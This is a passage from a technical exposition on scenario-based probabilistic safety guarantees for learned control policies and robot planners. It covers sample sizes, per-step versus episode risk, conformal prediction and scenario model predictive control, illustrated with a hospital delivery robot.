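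Cloete and colleagues shortened the limit in their reach-avoid experiment from 100 steps to 21. They describe finding a good limit by counting the violations in episodes cut to each possible length. If the same episodes are then used for the certificate, the limit is another choice made on the test data. Dividing β by 100 accounts for all 100 possible lengths. For 10,000 episodes without violations at β = 10⁻⁷, this raises ε from 0.16 to 0.21 per cent. Using fresh episodes at the chosen length avoids this increase.

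Correlated episodes can weaken the guarantee far more. Suppose the hospital records its 1,375 runs over 25 days, 55 runs a day, and the danger depends entirely on conditions that last all day, such as building work. It then has only 25 independent scenarios. If all 25 days were safe, the formula gives ε = 42 per cent at β = 10⁻⁶, instead of 1 per cent. Violations clustered on a few days would reveal the correlation, but if the test has no violations, the hospital can compare the runs' worst margins instead. If these vary much more between days than within a day, the runs are not independent, and the hospital should record more days rather than more runs per day.

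A simulator can supply thousands of independent episodes, but the certificate then applies to the simulated hospital. If the probability of every event in an episode differs by at most two percentage points between the simulated and real hospitals, a bound of 1 per cent in simulation becomes 3 per cent in reality. Running more simulations does not reduce this two-point difference. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, assume that the sampled trajectories represent deployment and call this assumption trivial. It is mathematically simple but hard to satisfy, and their introduction lists differences between training and deployment among the obstacles to safety.

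A few real runs can reveal a bad simulator. If the true risk were 1 per cent, the probability of three or more violations in the first 20 real deliveries would be about one in 1,000. But 20 clean deliveries do little to confirm the simulator, because on their own they show only that the risk is below 14 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

The last error is to read β as the probability that an issued certificate is false. That probability also depends on which policies people submit for testing.

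For example, a weak test with 300 episodes and β = 0.05 gives a bound of 0.99 per cent when no episode has a violation. A developer submits 1,000 policies to this test. Ten of them never touch anything, and the other 990 have a true risk of 1.1 per cent, slightly above the bound. Each of the 990 passes with a probability of 3.6 per cent, so about 36 of them pass along with the ten safe ones. Nearly four fifths of the certificates are therefore false, although β is only 5 per cent, and no one could detect this from a single certificate. With 1,375 episodes and β = 10⁻⁶, only about one certificate in 40,000 would be false for the same 1,000 policies. A tiny β is therefore a practical choice, given how few extra episodes it requires.

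### Whole environments as scenarios

An episode certificate averages over everything that varies between episodes. Suppose a manufacturer tests its robot in many hospitals and finds violations in 1 per cent of runs. The robot may be slightly risky everywhere, or it may violate the constraint on every run in one hospital out of a hundred. A hospital manager deciding whether to buy the robot needs to know which, so each scenario should be a hospital rather than a run.

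*Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) takes this approach. In one of its examples, a drone has to reach a target zone without hitting obstacles, and the wind differs from day to day. Each setting of the wind and the other parameters defines an environment, a Markov decision process with its own transition probabilities. The user doesn't know the distribution of the settings or the transition probabilities, but can sample environments and fly the drone in them.

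They use half of 600 sampled environments to train the policy and the other half to verify it. (One benchmark, a communication protocol called Firewire, has only 150 environments for verification.) In each verification environment, they count how often an action in a given state led to each next state, and turn these counts into an interval for every transition probability. With probability at least 0.9999, all the intervals for one environment contain the true values. The worst performance that the intervals allow is a lower bound on the policy's real performance in that environment. The lowest of these bounds over the verification environments is the performance guarantee, and the scenario approach limits the risk that a new environment falls below it.

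This program again has one variable, but the scores are now estimates that may be wrong. The chance that all 300 lower bounds are correct is about 97 per cent, which is below the 99 per cent overall confidence that Schnitzer and colleagues want. Their theorem therefore allows a few of the bounds to be wrong and treats those environments as discarded, which slightly increases the risk bound.

For the drone, the verified probability of completing a flight is 0.71, and the bound on the risk of a lower probability in a new environment is 2.7 per cent. The fixed-policy formula would give 1.5 per cent if the performance in every environment were known exactly, so part of the difference comes from having to estimate it. The drone's probability of completing a flight fell below 0.71 in 0.3 per cent of 1,000 fresh environments. The other four benchmarks with 300 verification environments have the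 same risk bound, with observed risks between 0.2 and 0.5 per cent. For Firewire, the bound is 5.5 per cent, and Schnitzer and colleagues observed a risk of 0.4 per cent.

The user can also discard the worst environments to obtain a better performance guarantee at a higher risk. Discarding five raises the drone's risk bound to 5.2 per cent, against an observed risk of 2.3 per cent. Discarding ten raises the bound to 7.5 per cent, against an observed 5.7 per cent. The observed risks are much closer to the bounds than before any environments were discarded. The bound has to hold for every distribution of environments, so it looks loosest when the true risk is close to zero.

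These risks are probabilities of meeting a bad environment. Up to 29 per cent of flights may still fail in an environment that meets the guarantee, and every flight might fail in the 2.7 per cent of environments that don't, so the guarantee allows about 31 per cent of all flights to fail. A user who cares only about the next flight would do better to sample a new environment for every episode and count failures directly.

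*PAS*, by Singh and Easwaran, also uses scenario optimisation to verify a learned policy. Prashant and Easwaran (2026) again treat a trajectory as a scenario, but they produce a map of the states from which the policy behaves safely. They label whole trajectories as safe or unsafe, which covers rules that no single state can break, such as a limit on a vehicle's average speed. They then use the labels to fit two boundaries around the safe states, one for a low tolerated violation probability and one for a higher one. Safety is least certain for states between the two boundaries. A neural network that has learned the distribution of states generates more of these states, and the policy trains on them. This further training changes the policy, so a bound for the improved policy needs trajectories sampled from that policy.

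### One fixed but unknown environment

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* objects to certificates of this kind because a scenario bound holds only for the distribution that supplied the samples. A robot usually works in one building with one set of physical laws, which are unknown but fixed, and were not drawn from the engineer's distribution. A policy that is safe in 97 per cent of sampled environments may therefore be permanently unsafe in the one where the robot works.

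How serious this objection is depends on what the hospital samples. If it records episodes in its own building, every episode comes from the true environment. Only the starting points, the people and the robot's own choices are random, so the bound requires no distribution over buildings. A manufacturer that serves many hospitals has a real population of environments, and a bound on the fraction of bad ones may be what it wants. The objection is strongest when an engineer invents a range of friction values or reaction times, samples from it, and presents the result as a guarantee for one real robot.

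The alternative in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* is to draw so many models of the environment that at least one of them is close to the truth. It assumes that the true dynamics differ from a prior model by a function whose norm, a measure of its size and roughness, is at most a known number B. The algorithm draws M random functions from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, and requires the policy to be safe in all of them with some margin to spare. With probability at least 1 − δ, one of the M functions lies within a distance ζ of the true dynamics everywhere, provided that

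M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−n(B²/2 + φ(ζ)))),

where n is the number of state variables and φ(ζ) grows as the required distance shrinks. The policy is safe in the sampled function that lies close to the truth, and the margin covers the remaining difference.

The required number of models grows exponentially with n. If B²/2 + φ(ζ) equals 3 and δ is 0.01, two state variables require 1,856 models and four require about 750,000. The paper reports that far fewer were enough in its experiments, but the theorem does not cover those smaller samples. The user must also know B in advance. The method replaces the assumption about where the environment came from with one about how far the environment can differ from the prior model, and its guarantee still covers only the expected cost.

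## From a per-step bound to a whole episode

Many safety methods limit the probability of a violation at each step and leave the user to work out the probability for the whole episode. One reviewer of a safe-control paper worried that such guarantees allow a high chance of failure in the long term, according to a meta-review from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The worry is justified, but the usual way of turning a per-step bound into an episode bound can overstate the risk many times over. The hospital needs to know how much of the bound's growth reflects a real increase in risk, because only a safer robot or a shorter episode can reduce that part.

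### Growth of the risk itself

Suppose the robot touches something with probability 0.001 at every step, independently of all other steps. The probability that it completes T steps without contact is 0.999^T, so the episode violation probability is 1 − 0.999^T. This is 0.095 for 100 steps and 0.63 for 1,000 steps. No valid upper bound can be lower than these values, however many episodes the hospital samples. For a risk of 1 per cent over 1,000 steps, the per-step contact probability would have to be about 0.00001.

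Steps in a real corridor are not independent, but the probability of a safe episode still has an exact formula. In *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision* (2023), de Groot, Ferranti and colleagues write it as a product with one factor per step. Each factor is the probability that the robot is safe at that step, given that it was safe at every earlier step. If the conditional risk never exceeds h, the episode violation probability is at most 1 − (1 − h)^T, even if the steps are dependent. One way to show that the conditional risk stays within h is to prove that the next step has a risk of at most h from every safe state the robot can reach. A test that averages over the states the robot visits does not prove this.

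### The union bound

Let p₁, …, p_T be the per-step violation probabilities, averaged over all episodes, and suppose that none exceeds ε. As the comparison with expected cost showed, the episode violation probability is at most the mean number of contact steps per episode. That mean is the sum of the per-step probabilities. Therefore

P(at least one violation) ≤ p₁ + … + p_T ≤ Tε.

This is the union bound, also called Boole's inequality. It holds for any dependence between the steps, and it is vacuous once T is at least 1/ε.

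If the probability of a violation is ε = 0.01 at each of T = 100 steps, the union bound on the probability of at least one violation in the episode is 1. The actual probability is 0.63 if the steps are independent, and 0.01 if the violations coincide completely, so that one delivery in 100 is in contact with something at every step and the rest have no contact.

The probability of a violation somewhere in the episode can also be 1. A robot that touches something exactly once in every delivery, at a random step, has a per-step probability of 0.01 but never completes a delivery without contact. Per-step probabilities alone therefore cannot give a tighter bound than Tε, and it is a mistake to use the independence formula instead because the steps look independent.

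### Correlation over time

The sum of the per-step violation probabilities equals the episode violation probability multiplied by the mean number of contact steps in episodes that have any. If the robot scrapes along a trolley for an average of ten steps in those episodes, the sum is ten times the episode violation probability.

Correlation can also come from conditions that last for a whole delivery. Suppose one delivery in ten passes building work and has a contact probability of 0.01 at each step, while the other nine carry no risk. The average per-step probability is again 0.001. The table compares this case with independent steps and with complete coincidence, where one delivery in 1,000 is in contact at every step.

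| Steps T | Complete coincidence | Building work | Independent steps | Union bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 per cent | 1.0 per cent | 1.0 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 100 | 0.1 per cent | 6.3 per cent | 9.5 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 1,000 | 0.1 per cent | 10 per cent | 63 per cent | 100 per cent |

With building work, the risk levels off at 10 per cent because nearly every delivery that passes the work has had a contact by then. The union bound keeps rising because it also includes later contacts in the same deliveries.

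The bound can grow even when the journey stays the same. If the hospital checks for contact ten times a second instead of once, T is ten times larger, and so is the sum if each contact lasts for several seconds. *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2015) examines this effect for linear systems with Gaussian noise. As the number of checkpoints along a fixed path increases, the sum of the collision probabilities tends to infinity and the independence formula tends to 1, whatever the true risk. In the paper's two examples, the true risk was about 1 per cent. Checking less often doesn't solve the problem, because the robot may hit something between two checkpoints. For this reason, *Real-Time Stochastic Kinodynamic Motion Planning via Multiobjective Search on GPUs* (2016) states that neither formula is guaranteed to be an upper or lower bound on the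 true collision probability.

De Groot and colleagues note that an inflated bound can leave a planner with no acceptable path, so the robot freezes. Planners can divide the total risk unequally among the steps, for example by allowing more at a doorway than in an empty corridor. But *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* (2023) points out that a method of this kind still ignores correlation, so it becomes more conservative as the number of time steps grows.

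Counting only the first violation removes the excess. The events "first contact at step 1", "first contact at step 2" and so on cannot occur together, so their probabilities sum exactly to the episode violation probability. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) applies this to controller design by imposing one penalty when a trajectory becomes unsafe, however long it stays unsafe. The version based on Boole's inequality imposes a penalty at every unsafe step. In the paper's numerical comparison, the single penalty gave less conservative policies.

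### Sampling steps or sampling episodes

Suppose the hospital wants an episode violation probability of at most 0.01 over T = 1,000 steps, with β = 10⁻⁶. To use the union bound, it must show that the average per-step violation probability is at most 0.00001. If no sample contains a violation, this takes ln β / ln(1 − 0.00001), or about 1.38 million, independent one-step samples. The whole-episode certificate takes 1,375 episodes without a violation, or 1.375 million steps.

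Both totals are close to T ln(1/β)/ε, because dividing the permitted risk by T multiplies the number of samples by T, and each episode already contains T steps.

However, the per-step samples must be independent, and 1,000 steps from one drive are not. If the robot has to start a new delivery for each sample and drive to a randomly chosen step, it covers an average of about 500 steps per sample, so the 1.38 million samples require roughly 690 million steps. Per-step sampling is competitive only if the hospital can obtain the states directly, for example from a simulator that can start in any state, or from a very large fleet that contributes one random step per delivery.

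Certifying every step number separately takes even more data. *CC-VPSTO* (2024), a paper on robot motion planning, explains that the user must divide both the risk and the confidence parameter by the number of steps, and by the number of obstacles if each has its own bound. With one obstacle, each of the 1,000 steps needs ε = 10⁻⁵ and β = 10⁻⁹. That takes about 2.1 million episodes, even if every episode supplies one sample for each step. Nearly all of the increase comes from dividing ε, because dividing β by 1,000 raises the number of samples by only half.

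Above all, the sampled states must have the same distribution as the states the policy visits, averaged over the steps of an episode. A developer who places the simulated robot at random points on the floor plan breaks this condition. Suppose the robot risks contact only in a narrow doorway, where it has a contact at one step in 100. The doorway accounts for one in 100,000 of the sampled states, but for ten of the 1,000 steps in a real delivery. The test has an 87 per cent chance of finding no violation and certifying a risk of at most 1 per cent, although the true risk is 9.6 per cent if the doorway steps are independent. If the developer knows that no group of states is more than c times as frequent under the policy as in the sampling distribution, cTε is a valid bound. Here c is at least 1,000, so the bound exceeds 1 and is vacuous.

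The one-step samples must also come from the policy and environment that the hospital will use, and each must record any contact that occurs between one decision and the next. The requirement must be one that can be checked separately at each step. No single step shows whether the robot will reach its goal by the deadline, so this method cannot certify a reach-avoid requirement without further analysis.

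Even a perfect per-step test can fail to certify a good robot, because it counts every step of a long contact, as a limit on expected cost does. More data do not change this. The episode test counts the contact once, so it can certify such a robot, given enough episodes to allow for the few violations.

### Conformal prediction over trajectories

Conformal prediction uses errors on held-out data to bound the error in the next case. The hospital could use it to decide how far the robot should stay from a pedestrian's predicted position. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) proves that split conformal prediction, the version with a separate calibration set, reduces to a scenario-based approach.

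For a single step, the user computes the prediction error on each of n recorded trajectories that were not used to train the predictor. The p-th smallest error, with p = (n + 1)(1 − δ) rounded up, becomes the radius of a region around the next prediction. The error on a new trajectory is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 errors, so it falls within the radius with probability at least 1 − δ. This probability is over the draw of both the n recorded trajectories and the new one, so a single number δ replaces ε and β.

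A robot that plans several steps ahead needs the pedestrians' position at every step to fall within the region predicted for that step. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, calibrate each of the T regions at δ/T and apply Boole's inequality. The data must be independent, complete trajectories. They also assume that the robot's actions don't change how the pedestrians move, which they expect to hold approximately if the robot drives cautiously. In a narrow hospital corridor, people who step aside for the robot would break this assumption.

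Longer horizons make the regions larger and require more data. If p exceeds n, the radius is infinite, so the user needs at least T/δ − 1 calibration trajectories. For δ = 0.05, that is 399 trajectories for 20 steps and 19,999 for 1,000 steps.

The alternative is to give each trajectory a single score, its worst error at any step. Calibrating this score at δ covers all T steps together, and 19 trajectories are enough for a finite radius. But prediction errors usually grow with time, so the last step would dominate the score and make the early regions needlessly large. Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, therefore multiply the error at each step t by a weight α_t before taking the maximum. If the calibrated maximum is C, the region at step t has radius C/α_t. They choose the weights on one set of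 trajectories and calibrate C on another, because using the same data for both would invalidate the guarantee.

They compared the two approaches at δ = 0.05 in 100 trials each on simulated pedestrians and on the altitude of a simulated F-16 fighter jet. The table gives the average share of new trajectories that stayed within their regions at every step.

| Test | Steps T | Target | One region per step at δ/T | One score per trajectory |
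|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 20 | 95 per cent | 99.45 per cent | 95.58 per cent |
| F-16 altitude | 25 | 95 per cent | 99.3 per cent | 95.3 per cent |

Both approaches met the target, but the union bound needed larger regions. In the pedestrian test, the calibration set of about 600 trajectories was so small for a level of δ/20 that the rule selected the largest recorded error at every step. If misses at the 20 steps had been independent, they would have affected about 3 per cent of trajectories, but the observed share was 0.55 per cent. Most of the difference must come from trajectories that were badly predicted at several steps, which the union bound counts once for each miss.

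Lin and Bansal apply the single-score idea to safety. They run a learned controller from sampled starting states and certify it using the worst margin in each run, as in the fixed-policy test. In a problem with three cars, lowering the certified safety level from 99.999 to 99.974 per cent raised the certified volume of starting states from 0.56 to 0.81.

### Guarantees on the long-run share of violations

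Conformal prediction in this form fails if conditions change after calibration. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, instead adjusts the region after every observation. Let err_t be 1 if the error at step t exceeds the radius, and 0 otherwise. The method aims for a share α of such misses by updating a working level α_t:

α_(t+1) = α_t + λ(α − err_t).

A miss lowers the working level, which widens the next region, and a hit narrows it slightly. The step size λ sets the speed of adjustment. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, restate the resulting guarantee. With α₁ as the starting level, the share of misses in the first T steps differs from α by at most

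(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + λ)/(Tλ).

This holds for any sequence of data, even one chosen by an opponent. With α = α₁ = 0.01 and λ = 0.05, the number of misses differs from 0.01T by at most 20.8. Over 10,000 steps there will be between 80 and 120 misses, so the theorem rules out having none. Over a single delivery of 100 steps, it allows up to 21 misses.

The guarantee does not limit the probability that a delivery contains at least one miss. If every 100-step delivery contains exactly one miss, the share of misses is 1 per cent, but the probability of a miss during a delivery is 1. The theorem also implies a bound on the expected number of misses, αT + 1 + max{α₁, 1 − α₁}/λ, but that bound doesn't limit this probability either, because it exceeds 1 for every T and every choice of λ.

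A miss is also different from a collision. Huriot and colleagues monitor a learned safety value and hand control to a safer policy when the value may be too low. They call the result a soft guarantee because it limits how often the method misjudges that value. In simulated navigation with 1,000 steps per run, an average of 287 steps per run were unsafe according to the learned value without a filter, 140 with a fixed threshold and 20 with their method at α = 0.1. The average of 20 does not show how many runs had no unsafe steps. With their method, the robot also reached 0.8 goals per run, compared with 5.9 without a filter.

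A method can calibrate on whole trajectories and still bound the error on only a share of the steps. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, correct a robot's safety estimates for errors in its learned model of the world. For each calibration trajectory, they find the level that the error stays below on all but a fraction α_traj of the steps, and use these values to set the largest radius the filter may use. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − α_cal, the share of steps in a new trajectory whose error exceeds the radius is at most α + α_traj plus a term that shrinks as T grows. With α and α_traj both at 0.01, λ = 0.05 and T = 1,000, the bound allows the error to exceed the radius on up to 40 steps. If the user set α_traj to zero and always kept the largest radius, the calibration would cover every step of a trajectory, as in the single-score method, but the filter would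 no longer adapt.

Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, argue that long-run limits are the most practical assurance for many systems whose behaviour is unknown and changing. They criticize the standard update for reacting equally to a near miss and a catastrophe. Their version widens the region more after a severe violation and limits the average cost as well as the frequency of violations. Such a limit may suit a hospital robot that sometimes comes too close to people and then backs away. It is unsuitable where even the first violation causes serious harm.

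A user also cannot insert α into the union bound as if it were the risk at each step. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, show that tight control of the long-run share makes the risk at individual steps fluctuate. When the data are independent, the number of misses by a perfectly calibrated predictor has a standard deviation of √(α(1 − α)T). For α = 0.01 and a million steps, this is about 100 misses, but the adaptive method in the example above must stay within 20.8 of its target. To do so, it has to make some regions too large and others too small. They prove that this extra fluctuation is avoidable if the permitted deviation of the share shrinks no faster than 1/√T. If it shrinks faster, the accumulated error in the per-step probabilities must grow faster than √T.

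Some results in reinforcement learning use the term "step-wise" for a total over training. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) adds up the amount by which each visited state exceeds a safety threshold, and proves that the total grows roughly like the square root of the number of training steps. The average violation per step therefore tends to zero. But the learner cannot avoid every violation, because it starts without knowing which states are unsafe.

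### Risk over many episodes

The same arithmetic applies when deployment repeats the episode. If a certificate limits the violation probability of one delivery to ε, the probability of at least one violation in M deliveries is at most Mε. If the deliveries are independent draws from the certified distribution, it is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^M. With ε = 0.01 and 50 deliveries a day, the second bound is 63 per cent after two days. Over a year of 18,250 deliveries, the certificate allows an average of about 183 with a contact.

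The confidence parameter β accumulates with each new test but not with each delivery, because all the deliveries rely on the same test. If a hospital recertifies the robot after each of 120 software updates, with β = 10⁻⁶ each time, the probability that at least one of the bounds is wrong is at most 0.00012.

To keep the risk over the whole year to 1 per cent, the hospital would need ε of about 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ per delivery. At β = 10⁻⁶, that takes about 25 million clean test deliveries, or 1,380 years of driving at the normal rate. Treating a whole year as one scenario gives almost the same figure, 1,375 clean years. A larger fleet collects the data sooner, but it makes more deliveries per year and so needs a smaller ε for each.

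Sampling alone therefore cannot certify a very low risk over years of operation, even if the robot is that safe. The hospital also needs to know how the robot moves and what can disturb it. It may then be able to show that the risk per delivery falls fast enough for the total to stay small, or that the robot can never leave a safe set of states.

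## Planning many steps at once

A robot can use a scenario program to choose its actions rather than to test a fixed policy. Suppose it must stay inside a marked lane while uneven flooring and slipping wheels push it off course. At each of T steps it applies m = 2 inputs, a forward and a sideways acceleration. With an open-loop plan, it computes all T pairs of inputs before it sets off and does not correct them on the way. Each scenario is a sequence of T disturbances, and the program minimizes its objective over plans that keep the robot in the lane at every step of every sampled sequence.

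If the robot's position depends linearly on the inputs, this program is convex and the binomial bound applies. Each scenario covers the whole drive, so ε limits the episode violation probability without a union bound. The horizon still affects the bound through the number of decision variables, d = mT.

### How the bound weakens

For ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁶, the explicit sample-size formula gives about 1,040 scenarios at T = 10 (d = 20) and about 6,730 at T = 100 (d = 200). Each additional step adds 63 scenarios. Solving the binomial equation directly lowers the totals to about 960 and 5,450, but they still rise steeply with T.

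If the hospital has only 1,000 recorded disturbance sequences, ε has to rise instead. The table gives the exact binomial bound for N = 1,000 and β = 10⁻⁶.

| Steps T | Variables d | Bound ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.7 per cent |
| 10 | 20 | 4.8 per cent |
| 50 | 100 | 15.1 per cent |
| 100 | 200 | 26.4 per cent |
| 250 | 500 | 57.4 per cent |
| 400 | 800 | 85.5 per cent |
| 500 | 1,000 | 100 per cent, less a ten-millionth |

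When T exceeds 500, d exceeds N. The binomial sum then includes all its terms and equals 1 for every ε, so the theorem no longer limits the violation probability.

This growth in the bound can reflect a real increase in risk. In a fully supported program, a plan that satisfies all 1,000 scenarios still has an average violation probability of d/(N + 1), which is 2 per cent at T = 10 and 20 per cent at T = 100. With more inputs to adjust, the solver can find a plan that runs right up to the edge of the lane in more of the sampled sequences, so a new sequence is more likely to push the robot out of the lane.

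### Feedback rules with few parameters

An open-loop plan also lets disturbances accumulate. After 100 uncorrected steps the robot may be anywhere across the corridor, and there may be no plan that keeps it in the lane in all N scenarios. A feedback rule corrects the inputs as the robot moves and can have far fewer variables than a list of inputs.

If the rule multiplies the measured position by a gain that the program chooses, later positions depend on products of the gain with itself, and the program is no longer convex. Writing each input as a linear function of past disturbances keeps the program convex. The robot can work out those disturbances by comparing its actual position with the one its model predicted.

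Suppose the hospital fixes a nominal route and the program chooses only a correction, which consists of two constants and four coefficients applied to the latest disturbance. If the same six numbers apply at every step, the explicit formula gives 596 scenarios for ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁶, whether the drive has 10 steps or 100. However, the drive may be slower under the best rule of this form than under the best plan, and if the rule is too crude, there may be no choice of the six numbers that satisfies all the scenarios.

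Richer rules can have more variables than the open-loop plan. If each pair of inputs may react separately to every earlier two-dimensional disturbance, d is 2T², which is 200 at T = 10 and 20,000 at T = 100. For constrained linear systems, *On the sample size of randomized MPC for chance-constrained systems* (Grammatico, 2014) computes the largest number of constraints that can be active and uses it to derive a sample size that grows only linearly with the horizon. A case study on building climate control showed the advantage over the existing bound.

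### Constraints that involve few variables

The hospital may accept a separate limit for each step, such as at most a 5 per cent probability of being outside the lane at step 40. This gives a multi-stage program with T chance constraints. The classic theory can merge them into one constraint that must hold at the strictest permitted level, but the count d then applies to all of them together. *Randomized Solutions to Convex Programs with Multiple Chance Constraints* instead gives each constraint its own number of scenarios, which depends on that constraint's support rank.

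The support rank is the number of directions in the decision space in which a constraint can bind. Formally, let L be the largest linear subspace of the decision space that every sampled version of the constraint leaves unrestricted. The support rank is

ρ = d − dim L,

and no sample can give the constraint more than ρ support constraints, so ρ can replace d in the binomial sum. The robot's position at step 5, for instance, depends only on the first five pairs of inputs. In a plan with 200 variables, the constraint at that step has a rank of at most 10.

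The rank is often much lower. Schildbach, Fagiano and colleagues (2013), in *The Scenario Approach for Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, prove that if the dynamics are known and linear and the disturbances are added to the state, the rank is at most the number of directions in which the constraint restricts the state. The lane restricts only the robot's sideways position. In every scenario, a change to the plan affects the constraint at step 40 only if it changes the sideways position at that step, so that constraint has rank 1. At ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁶, a rank of 1 requires 270 scenarios, however long the plan is.

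This saving disappears if the hospital wants a guarantee for the whole drive. The union bound over 100 steps requires ε = 0.0005 and β = 10⁻⁸ at each step, which takes about 36,800 scenarios even with a support rank of 1. A joint constraint on all 100 steps has 200 variables but needs only 5,450 scenarios. Support rank therefore helps when the user needs a limit for each step rather than for the whole drive.

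Helly's dimension is the largest number of support constraints that any sample can produce, and it is usually hard to compute directly. Geng and Xie describe the support rank as one upper bound on it, and they cite Zhang and co-authors (2015) for other bounds that exploit a problem's structure.

### Counting after the plan is made

With the bound based on observed complexity, the hospital can keep both the open-loop plan and the guarantee for the whole drive. Suppose it solves the program with T = 100 and N = 1,000, and finds that 20 disturbance sequences suffice to reproduce the plan. At β = 10⁻⁶, ε is 5.5 per cent instead of 26.4. But if 200 sequences are needed, ε is 27.7 per cent, and the hospital must collect more data or shorten the plan.

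### Scenario-based model predictive control

In practice, a robot rarely follows a long plan to the end, because it can make a better one once it has measured where its last action took it. Model predictive control, including its scenario version, makes a new plan at every step.

1. Measure the current state.
2. Draw N disturbance sequences, each covering the next H steps.
3. Compute the H inputs with the lowest average cost that satisfy the constraints in all N sequences.
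4. Apply the first of these inputs and discard the rest.
5. At the next step, start again with the new state and new sequences.

The planning horizon H may be much shorter than the episode. Several groups developed versions of this method. *A Randomized Approach to Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (Prandini, Garatti and Lygeros) addresses linear systems with unbounded disturbances, where no plan can be safe in the worst case. *Robust Model Predictive Control via Scenario Optimization* (Calafiore and Fagiano, 2012) allows uncertainty in the model as well as disturbances, and doesn't require the set of possible models to be convex or even connected. For disturbances added to the state, *Randomized Model Predictive Control for stochastic linear systems* (Schildbach, Calafiore and colleagues, 2012) gives a program no more complex than the one for a system without disturbances. Such a disturbance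 only shifts each limit, so the program needs just the tightest sampled version of each limit.

Early versions were very cautious when run in a loop because they chose N to certify the complete plan of mH variables, although the robot carries out only its first step. The 2013 paper by Schildbach and Fagiano's group starts from this observation. Of the planned inputs, only the m applied now affect the next state, so the constraint on that state has a rank ρ of at most m. This holds for every H, even if the dynamics are uncertain or the later inputs follow an elaborate feedback rule. Planning with feedback therefore requires no extra scenarios.

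The paper then bounds the average of the violation probability over the draw of the scenarios, instead of bounding it with high confidence:

E[V] ≤ ρ/(N + 1).

For a one-step plan, this bound follows from symmetry. If the disturbance that the robot actually meets is added to the N sampled ones, it can cause a violation only if it is a support constraint, meaning that removing it from the enlarged program would change the solution. At most ρ of the N + 1 disturbances are support constraints, and all N + 1 are equally likely to be the real one, so the probability of a violation is at most ρ/(N + 1). Schildbach and Fagiano's group prove the same bound for longer plans.

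With two inputs and ε = 0.05, the robot needs N = 2/0.05 − 1 = 39 scenarios at each step. The bound holds from any state the robot may be in, so the expected share of steps that end in a violation is at most ε over any number of steps T. The long-run share is also at most ε with probability 1. Both results assume that disturbances at different steps are independent and identically distributed, that the robot can measure its state, and that the program has a solution at every step. The method does not itself guarantee a solution, but the 2012 paper shows how tighter constraints can provide one for linear systems with additive disturbances.

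Schildbach and colleagues tested the 2013 method on a simulated system with two state variables and two inputs, planning five steps ahead. Both state variables had to stay at or above 1, with violations at no more than 10 per cent of steps. The formula gives 19 scenarios. Over 10,000 steps, 9.87 per cent ended in a violation, close to the permitted limit. Earlier methods needed about 400 scenarios for the same problem and produced violations at about 0.05 per cent of steps. They needed about 900 scenarios when the planning horizon rose to 20 steps.

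With so few scenarios, the controller is erratic because a single extreme sample can dominate a plan. In the same test, drawing 5,723 scenarios and discarding 500 at each step reduced the standard deviation of the cost from 0.54 to 0.37, but reduced the average cost only from 3.78 to 3.68.

### What the average leaves open

The method needs few scenarios partly because it drops the confidence parameter and bounds only the average violation probability. For a constraint of rank 2, keeping that average at or below 5 per cent at one step requires 39 scenarios, while showing with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶ that the violation probability itself is at most 5 per cent requires 326. With 39 scenarios, the violation probability depends on the draw. In the fully supported case, it exceeds 10 per cent at about one step in eleven and is well below 5 per cent at other steps.

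The larger reduction comes from counting violating steps instead of drives that contain one. As with a limit on expected cost, the proof then needs only a bound for each step, regardless of how the violations cluster. In 100 steps with ε = 0.05, the guarantee allows an average of at most five steps outside the lane. Because the 5 per cent bound applies after any history, the episode violation probability is at most 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 per cent, which is valid but of no use to the hospital.

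The robot can recover a useful bound by allowing less risk at each step. This works because the bound holds at each step, unlike the long-run share in adaptive conformal inference. To keep the episode violation probability at 5 per cent over 100 steps, the robot needs a per-step level of about 0.051 per cent, which requires 3,900 scenarios at each step. This number again grows in proportion to T. The robot must draw new scenarios at every step, so one delivery requires 390,000. A simulator can supply that many, but a set of recorded disturbances probably cannot.

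Schildbach and colleagues have in mind applications where an occasional violation does little harm. For example, a room may be slightly too cold for a few minutes, and wind turbine blades can tolerate some high loads over their working life.

### A barrier filter on the first step

A controller that constrains only the next state can be short-sighted. It may let the robot approach a wall at full speed and discover one step too late that it cannot brake. do Nascimento, Papachristodoulou and Margellos (2024), in *Probabilistically safe controllers based on control barrier functions*, address this with a function h of the state that is at least 0 where the system is safe and negative where it is not. (Other barrier methods reverse the sign.) Their constraint is

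h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(current state),

with γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.2, the safety margin may shrink by at most a fifth in one step, so the system has to slow down as it nears the boundary.

The controller plans several steps ahead to perform well, but it imposes this condition only at the first step, for every sampled disturbance. The result on average violations then applies with N ≥ ρ/ε − 1. In the main example, four simulated drones must swap places in pairs without colliding. There are six pairs of drones to keep apart, so the rank ρ is 6, and 119 scenarios suffice for ε = 0.05. The drones did not collide, though the smallest value of h was only 0.0054.

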